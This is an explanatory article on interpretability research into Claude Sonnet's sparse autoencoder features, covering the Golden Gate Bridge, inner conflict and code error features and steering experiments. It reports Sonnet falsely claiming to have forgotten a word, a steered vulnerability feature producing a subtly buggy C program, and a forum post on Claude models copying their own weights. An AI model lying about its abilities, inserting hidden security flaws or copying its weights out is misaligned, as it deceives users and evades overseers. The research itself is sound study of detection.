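A later method, described in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), uses no labels. A language model reads 15 texts that activated a feature and writes ten more like them. The feature's score is the share of new texts that activate it. In a dictionary of about a million features for Google's Gemma 2, most features scored well, but 82 of the 1,347 most interpretable ones scored 0.5 or less. To check whether the low scores came from poor imitations, people compared some of the new texts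 that didn't activate a feature with real examples that did. They rated 79% of these failures as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that really had activated the feature.

Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, and the bridge feature comes from a far larger dictionary. Autoencoders with a plain ReLU, the design Anthropic used for Sonnet, were also among the least sensitive. However, the researchers tested only features that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, so their averages may not apply to a feature for something as rare as one bridge.

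### Several features for one word

Even when the bridge feature is active, it is not the only one that represents the bridge. The five features that the team found on the token "Bridge" show this, with the strongest first:

| Feature | What activates it |
|---|---|
| 34M/31164353 | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| 34M/17589304 | The word "bridge" in several languages |
| 34M/26596740 | Words in phrases involving "Golden Gate" |
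| 34M/21213725 | "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, including the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke" |
| 34M/27724527 | Names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square |

Judging by their labels, the last four features should also be useful in other contexts. "Brooklyn Bridge" should activate the features for the word "bridge", for named bridges and perhaps for landmarks, and "Golden Gate Park" should activate the one for "Golden Gate" phrases. Together, the four nearly identify the Golden Gate Bridge even without the first feature. The bridge feature represents a combination, like "blue square", and the dictionary also has features for the parts.

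The bridge feature is therefore not the only code for the bridge. If researchers set it to zero, the other four features would still carry much of the information that the text is about a famous bridge with "Golden Gate" in its name. Which features respond to the bridge also depends on the dictionary. In the 1M dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for popular tourist attractions that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel.

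### The feature's neighbours

The usual measure of how close two features' directions are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity of u and v = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so they are at right angles. Two vectors that point in opposite directions have a cosine similarity of −1. Doubling the length of either vector doesn't change their cosine similarity.

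Besides Alcatraz, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Presidio, the park at the bridge's southern end, close to the bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, all at least partly in California, were further away. Features for tourist destinations abroad, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were further still. Anthropic also listed neighbouring features for the Golden State Warriors basketball team, Governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco. None of the neighbours they named is another bridge. In this part of the space, closeness seems to depend more on a connection with San Francisco than on being the same kind of object.

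The autoencoder was trained without information about which concepts were related, so the arrangement is evidence that the directions reflect something Sonnet learned. It is also a little surprising, because features that tended to occur together in the toy models of superposition usually ended up at right angles, and the bridge and Alcatraz must often occur together. A likely reason for the difference is that the toy networks were trained only to rebuild their inputs, while Sonnet was trained to predict text, and much of what follows a mention of either landmark depends on its being in San Francisco. If both directions include a shared San Francisco part, a later layer can respond to that part whichever landmark is mentioned.

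A shared part could also explain some of the weak activations. For illustration, suppose that the directions for the bridge and Alcatraz have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and that the bridge feature's encoder projects onto the bridge direction and adds a bias of −1. A passage with only the bridge at strength 10 gives an activation of 10 − 1 = 9, while a passage with only Alcatraz at the same strength gives 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. An encoder can reduce this overlap by using a different direction from the decoder's. But if some overlap remains, a passage about Alcatraz that never mentions the bridge can still weakly activate the bridge feature.

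## Golden Gate Claude: what happened when the feature was turned up

A feature can respond reliably to the Golden Gate Bridge without affecting what the model writes. To test whether this one affects Sonnet's writing, Templeton and colleagues changed its activation while the model was running and looked at how the answers changed.

### How clamping works

The team used clamping, which means holding a feature's activation at a chosen value while the model runs. For each token, they take the activation vector x at the middle layer and pass it through the autoencoder. The reconstruction x̂ misses part of x, and they keep the missing part as an error term:

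x = x̂ + error

The reconstruction is the constant c plus the sum of each feature's activation a times its direction d. If the bridge feature is number 1, they replace a₁ with a target value t and leave everything else alone:

new x = c + t d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + error = x + (t − a₁)d₁

Clamping leaves the other terms unchanged, so it amounts to adding a multiple of one direction to the vector. The error term preserves the part of the vector that the dictionary misses. The later layers then run as usual on the new vector. The team did this at every token in both the user's question and the model's answer.

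To use invented numbers, suppose activation vectors have a length of 100 and the bridge feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data is 10. Clamping the feature to ten times its maximum means setting t to 100. At a token that mentions the bridge, where the activation is already 8, this adds 92 units of the bridge direction. At a token in a recipe, where the activation is 0, it adds 100. Adding a fixed vector of length 100 would instead bring the feature's activation to 108 at the first token and 100 at the second. The target can also be negative, which pushes the vector the opposite way along the feature's direction, although the encoder never produces a negative activation.

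### The bridge answers

Anthropic clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum and asked Sonnet about its physical form. Sonnet normally replied that it was software and had no body. With the feature clamped, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge: "My physical form is the iconic bridge itself". It then described the bridge's orange colour, towers and cables. VentureBeat printed both answers in May 2024.

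The transit infrastructure feature had a milder effect when clamped to five times its maximum activation. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, Sonnet normally suggested walking. With the feature clamped, it suggested walking across a bridge, although the question had not mentioned one.

Later that week, Anthropic put a version of Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up on its public website for 24 hours, under the name Golden Gate Claude. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogged about the demo, asked it for a chocolate-covered pretzel recipe, and one step was to wipe away any fog and pour the chocolate over the "bridge/brick combination".

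Anthropic stressed that it had not used a hidden instruction or further training to make the model play a part. It had changed only the activations, which it called a "precise, surgical change". The change was precise in that it affected a single direction, but it was also very large and applied to every token, which is why a request for a recipe produced instructions that nobody could follow.

### What the answers are evidence for

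The team had labelled the feature by looking at what activates it. When they turned it up in conversations where it would normally be inactive, the model wrote about the bridge. This tested the label against an effect the team had not used to choose it, and the label could easily have failed. If the direction had no effect on later layers, the answers would have stayed the same, and if it were an arbitrary mixture, they might have drifted to another subject or into nonsense. A model can write about so many subjects that it is very unlikely to have landed on the bridge by luck. Templeton and colleagues called results like this compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses the features.

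The vivid details in the answers are weaker evidence of the feature's effect than the change of subject. Once an answer contains "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", even an unsteered model would probably continue with towers and suspension cables. The feature is needed to explain why the bridge came up in the first place.

Turning up the feature's direction might have a fairly shallow effect, raising the scores of tokens such as "Golden" and "Bridge" and leaving ordinary prediction to produce the rest of the text. Or it might set off further processing in later layers, which would be closer to what people mean by activating a concept. A handful of published answers isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but in either case the direction would be a cause of text about the bridge.

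### Large values and normal use

By definition, Sonnet's bridge feature never reached ten times its maximum on any text in the training data. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features outside their normal range to get interesting results, and they mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. One could object that we learn little about a network's normal operation from its behaviour under such conditions.

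The team suspected that a feature has to be clamped well above its usual strength because clamping changes it alone, while in normal text several related features are active together. The words "Golden Gate Bridge", for example, also activate features for bridges in general, for "Golden Gate" phrases and for landmarks. If so, turning up the whole group should work at lower values.

The prompts probably affect the necessary strength as well. The feature's highest natural activations come from texts that are already about the bridge, while the demo's questions about pretzels or money strongly steer the model toward other topics. The necessary strength also varies between features, and the inner conflict feature changed an answer at only twice its maximum.

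At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. This is probably because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. In the invented example, clamping to ten times the maximum adds a vector of length 100 to one of length 100. If the two are at right angles, their sum has a length of √(100² + 100²), or about 141, and rescaling it to 100 leaves the original content at about 71% of its strength. Clamping to 100 times the maximum adds a vector of length 1,000, which leaves the original content at about 10%. Later layers would then receive very little information about the question or the sentence in progress, so nonsense would be likely whether or not the feature's label was right.

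Steering shows that later layers respond to the bridge direction when researchers add it, but those layers may not rely on it when Sonnet processes a travel guide that mentions the bridge. Turning the feature up in more conversations can't settle this. A better test is to remove a feature where it is naturally active, which the team did with some other features.

### Side effects on bias and politics

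The bridge feature is also one of the clearest cases, since Anthropic chose it for its straightforward meaning. Five months later, in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), the company tested how well features' labels predict their effects for less clear-cut concepts. Researchers steered Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, using steering factors from −20 to 20, and sampled ten answers to each of a set of multiple-choice questions.

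They first checked how much steering damaged the model. At steering strengths between −5 and 5, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, changed fairly little for all 29 features, and beyond that range it fell sharply. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) pointed out that stable accuracy might only mean that the features had little effect. That can't be true of all of them, because within the same range a feature for anti-abortion views raised the selection of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%.

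These two effects were what we would expect from the labels, but others were not. The anti-abortion feature also raised the selection of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%.

Part of the problem is that the labels name a topic but don't specify what turning the feature up will do. A feature that is active on discussions of gender bias could make answers more biased when turned up, or less biased, or just more preoccupied with gender. The effect of a bridge feature is easier to predict, because the natural expectation is that the model will mention the bridge more. Side effects on other topics are harder to explain as bad labelling. They may reflect associations the model learned, since people's views on abortion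 and immigration are correlated. Anthropic had also steered the tokens of the question, so a feature could have changed how the model interpreted the question as well as how it answered.

More encouragingly, turning up features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories tested. The multiple-perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% at a steering factor of 5. But Anthropic concluded that a feature's effects cannot always be predicted from the texts that activate it. In a preliminary comparison, written instructions to the model were about as well targeted as feature steering.

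### Detecting a concept and causing it

AxBench, the comparison that Wu and colleagues ran on two Gemma 2 models, tested the link between activation and effect on hundreds of concepts. For each concept, the steered model answered ten instructions at 14 different strengths. The researchers chose the best strength using half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half. Each rating, for concept, instruction and fluency, was 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

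score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

On AxBench, scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Golden Gate Claude might have done badly on this test, because its pretzel recipe included the bridge but was not much use as a recipe. A low AxBench score therefore shows only that steering with a feature did not produce a good answer that included the concept. Later layers may still use the feature.

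Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. Their detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. These are the averages over both models:

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
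| Subtracting average activation vectors | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe, a direction trained only to detect | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was nearly the best detector but the worst of the six steering methods. Even if a direction detects a concept accurately, that alone doesn't show that steering with the direction will affect the model.

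Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly. This suggests that bad labels were not the only problem, because choosing features that track the concept should have improved steering too.

These numbers may not apply directly to Sonnet. The Gemma models have 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and the concepts came from dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 131,000 features, while the bridge feature came from a dictionary of 34 million. Wu and colleagues also added a multiple of the feature's direction in their main experiments, while Anthropic clamped the bridge feature.

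### Choosing features by their effects

If activations are a poor guide to effects, researchers can choose features by measuring their effects. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguished input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes. They scored each feature on both counts and found that few scored highly on both. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as good, close to methods that use labelled examples.

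This makes the bridge feature look unusual, because it does both. Judging by the features that Arad and colleagues studied, most others probably do not.

Later papers also judge features by their effects but measure those effects differently. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. On three models, this ranking worked better for steering than the output score. *From Input to Output* (2026) used a language model to judge each feature from both the texts that activate it and the effects of changing it. On 500 AxBench concepts in the smaller Gemma model, this method beat using all the features by 23.2% and the output-score filter by 30.5%, on a measure that combines steering scores with the share of features kept. By those figures, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter.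 The large gain that Arad and colleagues found may therefore depend on the test.

### Coffee, coffins and two kinds of green

Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used a separate dictionary of about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. One feature in layer 18 behaved much like the bridge feature. It was active on mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed Llama's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it often did little.

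Other features had less reliable labels. A feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but it was also active on the word "coffin". When the researchers turned it down strongly and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to represent the letters "coff", so its label was wrong, but its effect matched its activations well.

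A tennis feature is harder to explain in this way. The unsteered model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. It switched to soccer at a steering coefficient of 1 and wrote about tennis only at 2. Perhaps weak steering towards tennis was enough to displace baseball but not to overcome the model's tendency to name more popular sports. Ronge and colleagues left the cause open. They chose examples to illustrate problems rather than sampling features at random, so we can't tell from their paper how common such cases are.

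Two features can also respond to the same word but affect the model's output differently. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features that were active on the word "green", mostly in computer code. Both were active when the model read a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "green" to "red", while suppressing the other did not change the answer.

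The Anthropic researchers found the difference by looking at which later features each one connects to. They ranked these connections by combining the strength of the link between two features with statistics on how often the two are active together. The feature that changed the answer led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other led to features for writing hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. The researchers then asked for the hex value of green. Suppressing the second feature now changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue), so the model did use this feature, but for writing hex codes rather than naming colours.

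To see whether connections help more generally, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when they suppressed it. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates by how likely each was to be that feature. The score was the position of the correct feature, scaled so that 0 means first and 1 means last. Random guessing would average 0.5.

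| Information about each feature | Average position |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts, and the tokens it directly makes more likely | 0.446 |
| Those texts, and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when it had only the activating texts, the kind of evidence behind the bridge feature's label. This was partly because the researchers had deliberately picked features that were hard to tell apart using such texts. Adding the later features helped, but not dramatically. A score of 0.355 in a group of five means the correct feature ranked between second and third on average. Ten groups is also a small sample, and Anthropic presented the result as preliminary.

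The same analysis could help show whether Sonnet's bridge feature mainly promotes the bridge's name or feeds into wider associations with San Francisco. But the three Sonnet dictionaries cover only the middle layer, so they contain no features from later layers for it to connect to.

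## The inner conflict feature: an abstract idea and its effect on an answer

Inner conflict has no single name and nobody can photograph it, so it is a harder test than the Golden Gate Bridge of the idea that Sonnet stores concepts as directions. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for it, number 284,095 in the 1M dictionary. They labelled it "Inner Conflict" when they mapped its neighbours, and "Internal conflicts and dilemmas" when they used it to change one of Sonnet's answers. The labels differ slightly in meaning, because a person can face a dilemma calmly, as when choosing between two good job offers, or feel conflicted with nothing to decide, as when they resent a friend they love.

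### What activates the feature

As with the bridge feature, the team printed five of the twenty texts that activated the inner conflict feature most strongly. In one, a character named Lambert is in "a terrible quandary", and in another, the speaker of a line of dialogue is "so torn". The other three look like comments from online discussions. One writer is conflicted about arbitration clauses, another describes a quandary facing a Mr. Thiel, and a third has mixed feelings about a court case and partly wants the company Psystar to win.

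All five texts contain "quandary", "conflicted" or "torn". These words look nothing alike, so the feature is not responding to spelling, unlike the Llama feature for "coffee" that was also active on "coffin". But it could still represent a small group of words with similar meanings rather than the situation they describe. The team addressed this problem for the bridge feature by testing it on other languages and a photograph, but they published no such test for inner conflict. A simple test would be a story that never names the conflict, such as one about a woman deciding whether to tell the police that her brother committed a crime.

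The team also left this feature out of the Claude 3 Opus scoring test, noting that more abstract features are harder to measure. A rater can usually tell whether a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge, but careful readers could disagree about whether a shopper who can't pick a colour, or a cabinet split over a war, is an example of inner conflict. If Opus gave such a passage a low score, the problem might be the feature, the label or how Opus interprets the term. One remedy would be to have several people rate the same passages and treat their level of agreement as the highest score a feature could reasonably get.

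It is even harder to find out how often the feature is inactive on text that involves inner conflict. Templeton and colleagues expected overly broad labels to be a bigger problem for more abstract features. If this feature represents only people saying that they feel torn, it would be inactive on the story about the brother.

The example texts came from The Pile and Common Crawl, two public text collections. Like the dictionary's training data, they include no chats in Sonnet's format. The examples therefore can't show what the feature responds to in a chat, where the team later used it.

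### The feature's neighbours

A feature's neighbours provide another check on its label, because they are found without using the labels. Templeton and colleagues again measured closeness by cosine similarity. Near the inner conflict feature, they found a region about balancing tradeoffs, beside one about opposing principles and legal conflict. Both were relatively far from a region about emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt. The neighbourhood did not separate into clean clusters, unlike the one around an immunology feature, where features for immunity in the legal or social sense were well away from the medical ones.

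Anthropic's announcement lists neighbouring features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22" (a trap whose own rules block every way out). Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, a short document aimed at businesses, adds "hesitation detection" and "competing tradeoffs", and describes these as concepts that Sonnet understands. The map supports only the weaker claim that the dictionary has features with these labels in this part of the space.

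The neighbouring features support a broad reading of the inner conflict label, because they include both logical inconsistencies, which involve no emotion, and breakups, which need not involve logic. Like being torn between options, both involve two things that separate or are incompatible. However, Anthropic picked these examples from a larger neighbourhood, which may include features that fit less well.

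It may seem odd that guilt and legal conflict can both be close to inner conflict but far from each other. For illustration, suppose that each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the inner conflict direction c:

guilt = 0.5c + √0.75 p

legal conflict = 0.5c + √0.75 q

Here p and q are vectors of length 1, at right angles to c, that represent whatever else each concept involves. The cosine similarity of guilt and legal conflict is then 0.25 + 0.75(p · q). If p and q are also at right angles to each other, the two concepts share only their inner conflict part, and their similarity is 0.25, half of what either has with inner conflict.

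The distances between regions on the maps are less reliable than the list of neighbours. The team drew the maps with UMAP, a method that projects a space with many dimensions onto two. UMAP is good at keeping close neighbours together but can distort longer distances, such as the gap between the legal region and the emotional one.

### Could this arrangement explain analogies?

Anthropic suggested that this kind of arrangement might explain Claude's skill at analogies and metaphors, but did not test the idea. It has some appeal because, if lawsuits and breakups both activate features with a shared part, later layers can respond to that part in either case. Sonnet could then use phrases it learned in one setting in the other, which would help it describe a failed merger as a divorce.

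But closeness alone doesn't make an analogy, which requires two pairs of things to differ in the same way, as in the word-vector tests of 2013. Anthropic reported no such measurement for the features around inner conflict. Features can also be close because their concepts are associated. The bridge feature's closest neighbours were mostly connected with San Francisco, while most people looking for a comparison would choose another bridge.

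A direct test would be to remove the part that the conflict features share while Sonnet writes analogies about conflict. If this harmed the analogies much more than removing an unrelated direction did, and did not affect the rest of the writing, it would lend some support to the suggestion that Sonnet uses the shared part to make analogies.

### The request to forget a word

The feature's best-known effect comes from a case study on deception. Templeton and colleagues wanted a simple prompt that reliably made Sonnet say something false, so they asked it to forget a word. By default, Sonnet falsely claimed it had forgotten the word.

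A transformer can't forget a word in this way, because its attention layers can draw on the earlier tokens in the conversation when it computes each new one. Sonnet could avoid repeating the word, but it could still draw on it for as long as the word stayed in the conversation. Agreeing to forget the word would therefore be false, so Sonnet has to turn down a harmless request to answer truthfully.

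The team found the inner conflict feature among those active immediately before Sonnet's answer. When they clamped it to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping a different feature, 1M/560566, which the team labelled as representing openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

We would expect the second result from the feature's label. The first is more surprising, because turning up "inner conflict" could just as easily have made Sonnet give an indecisive answer or write about someone else's dilemma.

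The objection that very large changes to a model's activations tell us little about the model also applies less to the inner conflict result than to the bridge answers. In the earlier example with invented numbers, clamping the bridge feature added up to 100 units to a vector of length 100. Suppose the inner conflict feature also had a maximum activation of 10, and an activation of 3 just before the answer. Clamping it to twice its maximum would add 17 units. If these are at right angles to the original vector, the new length is √(100² + 17²), or about 101.4, so after rescaling, later layers would receive the original content at almost 99% of its strength. Even so, twice the maximum is outside the feature's normal range, and the team did not publish the feature's activation before the answer.

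### Why the feature was active and why clamping worked

In the experiment, the feature was active before a false answer, and clamping it led to a true one. Clamping might have had the same effect even if the feature had been inactive, so the two observations need separate explanations.

The feature may have been active because Sonnet represented both the request and the fact that it could not comply, and the two conflicted. If so, the false answer was closer to a lie than to a mistake, since Sonnet had information that contradicted it.

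A more ordinary explanation is that the feature responds to text that resembles a dilemma. People often ask others to forget something in painful circumstances, so Sonnet's training data may have contained many such requests alongside talk of regret and mixed feelings. The feature would then be active on a request to forget whether or not anyone could carry it out. Also, with so many features active at once, one or two may well have labels that just happen to fit a story about deception. The team did not report how strongly this feature was active compared with the others, or estimate its effect on the default answer.

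The conflict between the request and the truth could also explain the effect of clamping. If the feature signals this conflict, a stronger signal might lead later layers to give the truth more weight.

But clamping could also have made a confession more likely without involving the clash. People who have just called themselves conflicted tend to continue frankly and in the first person. One of the feature's top examples continues with "on the one hand", and another with "Part of me wanted". An answer in that tone might well open by admitting a problem. Sonnet could then have produced the rest by ordinary prediction, just as it mentioned towers and cables after calling itself a bridge. It could copy the supposedly forgotten word from the conversation, and its training had probably included plenty of text about how language models work.

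The feature's neighbours make this explanation more plausible, because moving the model's activations along one direction also moves them along any direction close to it. If guilt has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with inner conflict, adding 17 units of inner conflict also adds 8.5 units along the guilt direction. Guilt might then contribute more to the confession than conflict does.

Alternatively, the false answer may simply have been easy to change. Llama's switch to soccer under weak tennis steering suggests that steering can displace a model's first choice without producing the labeled concept. If the truth was Sonnet's second choice, many different kinds of steering might have produced it. The result for openness and honesty is compatible with all of these explanations.

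### Missing controls

Templeton and colleagues compared the steered answer with Sonnet's default answer and with its answer when they clamped the openness and honesty feature instead. The first comparison shows that clamping made a difference. The second shows that the effect was not unique to the inner conflict feature, but an honesty feature is a poor control because anyone would expect it to produce honest answers.

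"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports no tests with an unrelated feature, with a random direction of the same size, or with the inner conflict feature set to zero. It describes a single prompt, without reporting how often the steered answer was true. The comparison of features with steering vectors does not include this case.

Others noticed the general problem at the time. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, called the experiments brilliant but had concerns. One reader who shared some of these concerns was content for Anthropic to postpone further robustness tests, but wanted significant progress within a year.

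Anthropic's tests of bias and politics features in October 2024 were a step in that direction, and they weaken the case for taking the inner conflict result at face value. In May, Templeton and colleagues had warned that their results could be misleading if the dictionary grouped narrow concepts related to dishonesty in a way that created illusions, or if a feature's effects differed from what its activations suggested. They had seen no evidence of either problem, but by October Anthropic had found the second in several features of the same model.

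Some fairly simple tests would help separate the explanations:

| Test | Expected result if a clash explains both observations | Expected result if it explains neither |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Sonnet to wait ten minutes before answering, which it can't do either | The feature is active before a false claim to have waited | The feature is inactive, because the request does not resemble a dilemma |
| Show Sonnet a story in which one person asks another to forget a word | The feature is weak or inactive | The feature is about as active as before |
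| Set the feature to zero before the default answer | The true answer becomes even less likely | Little changes |
| Clamp the feature and ask whether Sonnet has read the user's email, when it has not | Sonnet still denies it | Sonnet may confess to something it did not do |
| Push equally hard along unrelated directions | Sonnet still claims to have forgotten | Some of these pushes also produce the true answer |

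The email question is probably the most informative of these, because a push towards confession and a push towards the truth would produce opposite answers. The last test is the easiest to run, and a positive result would make the original experiment much less interesting. Each test would need to be repeated with many words and phrasings, since a single prompt can produce odd results for reasons unrelated to conflict.

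In October, Anthropic also proposed a gentler kind of steering, which multiplies a feature's activation and so has no effect where the feature is inactive. Adding a constant, by contrast, may put the model in a state that would never arise naturally. If tripling the activation before the answer were enough to make the model tell the truth, the feature's natural activity would look more relevant to the false answer, though the feature still might not represent conflict.

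Anyone using the feature to detect deception would also need to know how often it is active before honest answers. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are deceptive, and that the feature is active before 90% of those and 10% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it would flag 90 deceptive ones and 990 honest ones, so only one flag in twelve would be correct. A feature for dilemmas could easily have this problem, because people often ask Claude for advice about difficult choices.

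### Representing conflict and being in conflict

Even if every test supported the clash explanation, this would show that Sonnet represented a conflict in its own situation, not that it felt conflicted. The texts that activate the feature most strongly are about other people, such as Lambert and Mr. Thiel, and a reader can understand Hamlet's conflict without feeling it. First-person statements under steering are also not good evidence of what a model is like, since Sonnet said it was a bridge when the Golden Gate Bridge feature was clamped.

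Templeton and colleagues urged caution about this kind of inference, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. They also looked at which features were active when people asked Sonnet questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?" These included features for ghosts and souls, for AI becoming self-aware, and for saying "I'm fine" insincerely. Such features can have ordinary uses, so the last one is not necessarily a confession. The team suggested, for example, that Sonnet might use features for emotions when telling someone that it has none.

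Sonnet's behaviour looked more like inner conflict in a different experiment, in which the team clamped a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum. Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for writing it, and at one point wrote that it should be eliminated from the internet. The researchers found this unnerving and thought it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts".

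In one sense, the influences on Sonnet clearly conflicted. The clamp pushed it towards hate speech at every token, while its training favoured condemning hate speech, including what it had just written. But influences can conflict without the inner conflict feature being active, and the team did not report whether it was. The feature can also be active when nothing in the model conflicts, as when Sonnet reads about Lambert. Having a concept of conflict is therefore different from having conflicting influences on one's behaviour, and neither shows whether Sonnet has any experience.

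People who find the "forget" result suggestive can appeal to functionalism, the philosophical view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. On this view, a state that arises when the pleasing answer is false, and that makes an admission more likely, does part of what inner conflict does in people. The experiment gives slight evidence of both, since the feature was active in Sonnet's own conversation and turning it up led to an admission. People who think feelings require a body, or something else beyond causes and effects, will not find this persuasive.

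The forum post *Claude has angst what can we do* goes further and uses Anthropic's later research on emotion concepts to argue that Claude has feelings. It notes that Claude models' reports of distress seem to fit the experiments in which they copy their own weights to another computer. This is weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing would probably describe distress in such a situation whether or not it felt any. The post acknowledges that it relies on few cases, and its author lacked the access to the models needed to check whether a feature for desperation was active at those moments.

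Checking that feature would be an improvement, since it would connect the reports to something inside the model. But the question about Lambert would come up again, because the feature might track how desperate the situation sounds. To make the functionalist case for inner conflict, researchers would want to see a state that lasts, interferes with other tasks and changes what the model does next. Templeton and colleagues looked at the feature just before a single answer, so we can't tell from their experiment whether Sonnet had a state like that.

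## Code errors and California: how abstract features are and whether the model uses them

Templeton and colleagues used code to study Sonnet's more abstract features because an error such as dividing by zero is an error no matter who reads the program. Careful readers can disagree about whether a passage involves inner conflict. Code also lets researchers change one detail at a time and see whether a feature's activation changes with it.

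### The code error feature

The team started with a short Python function that should add two numbers, "left" and "right", but misspells the second as "rihgt". Feature 1M/1013764 was active almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. To find out what the feature represents, the researchers tried other inputs:

| Input | Feature active? | Label it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and in Scheme | Yes | Bugs in Python |
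| "turn rihgt" in English walking directions | No | Spelling mistakes |
| 1 divided by 0 in Python | Yes | Misspelt names in code |
| A request to print a message −1 times | Yes | Code that crashes |

Python accepts this request and prints nothing, which rules out the label in the last row. The ordinary texts that activated the feature included programs that add text to a number, write to an invalid memory address, or assert that 1 equals 2.

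These errors have no word in common, whereas all five published examples for inner conflict contained a word such as "torn". This makes the code error feature better evidence that Sonnet has directions for abstract concepts. But programmers often paste an error message after code that fails, so the feature could represent "an error message is likely to come next" rather than "this code is wrong".

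The steering experiments mostly fit both labels. When the team clamped the feature to three times its maximum on a correct program, Sonnet produced a false error message stating that Python can't add two whole numbers. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on the program with "rihgt", Sonnet gave 3 as the result of adding 1 and 2, as if the bug weren't there.

A third result fits "this code is wrong" better. The team added an extra ">>>" to the end of the prompt, the symbol Python displays when it is ready for a new line. With the feature again set to −5 times its maximum, Sonnet retyped the function and spelled "right" correctly. Making an error message less likely would not obviously lead the model to fix the spelling. However, Templeton and colleagues noted that this behaviour depended on the details of the prompt.

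The team did not claim that the code error feature covers every kind of error, and suspected that Sonnet has many features for different kinds. It was the only concrete example they had found of a code feature that spans very different languages. Their features for Python syntax worked to some extent on Java, a related language, but not on more distant ones such as Haskell.

Another code feature, for security vulnerabilities, was also active on images of people getting past security measures, and one for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) was active on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. When the team clamped the vulnerability feature to five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security bug. The program still looked normal, so clamping the feature did something more specific than make the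 code worse in general.

Features for errors also exist in other models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes directions in Google's Gemma 2 that predict when the model's code is wrong, with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines the share of flagged programs that are wrong with the share of wrong programs that are flagged. Directions for correct code scored only 0.504. This difference would make sense in a sparse code, because a network could treat working code as the default and use a feature only for exceptions. But F1 also depends on how common errors are. If 70% of the programs were wrong, a detector that flagged every program would score 0.82.

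### The addition feature

The code error feature responds to many things that look different. Feature 1M/697189 passes a harder test by activating on some text but not on other text that looks almost the same.

This feature is active on the names of functions that add numbers. If a program defines "bar" as a function that adds, the feature is active when the program later uses "bar", but it is inactive if "bar" multiplies instead. The name doesn't indicate what the function does, so Sonnet has to get that information from the definition.

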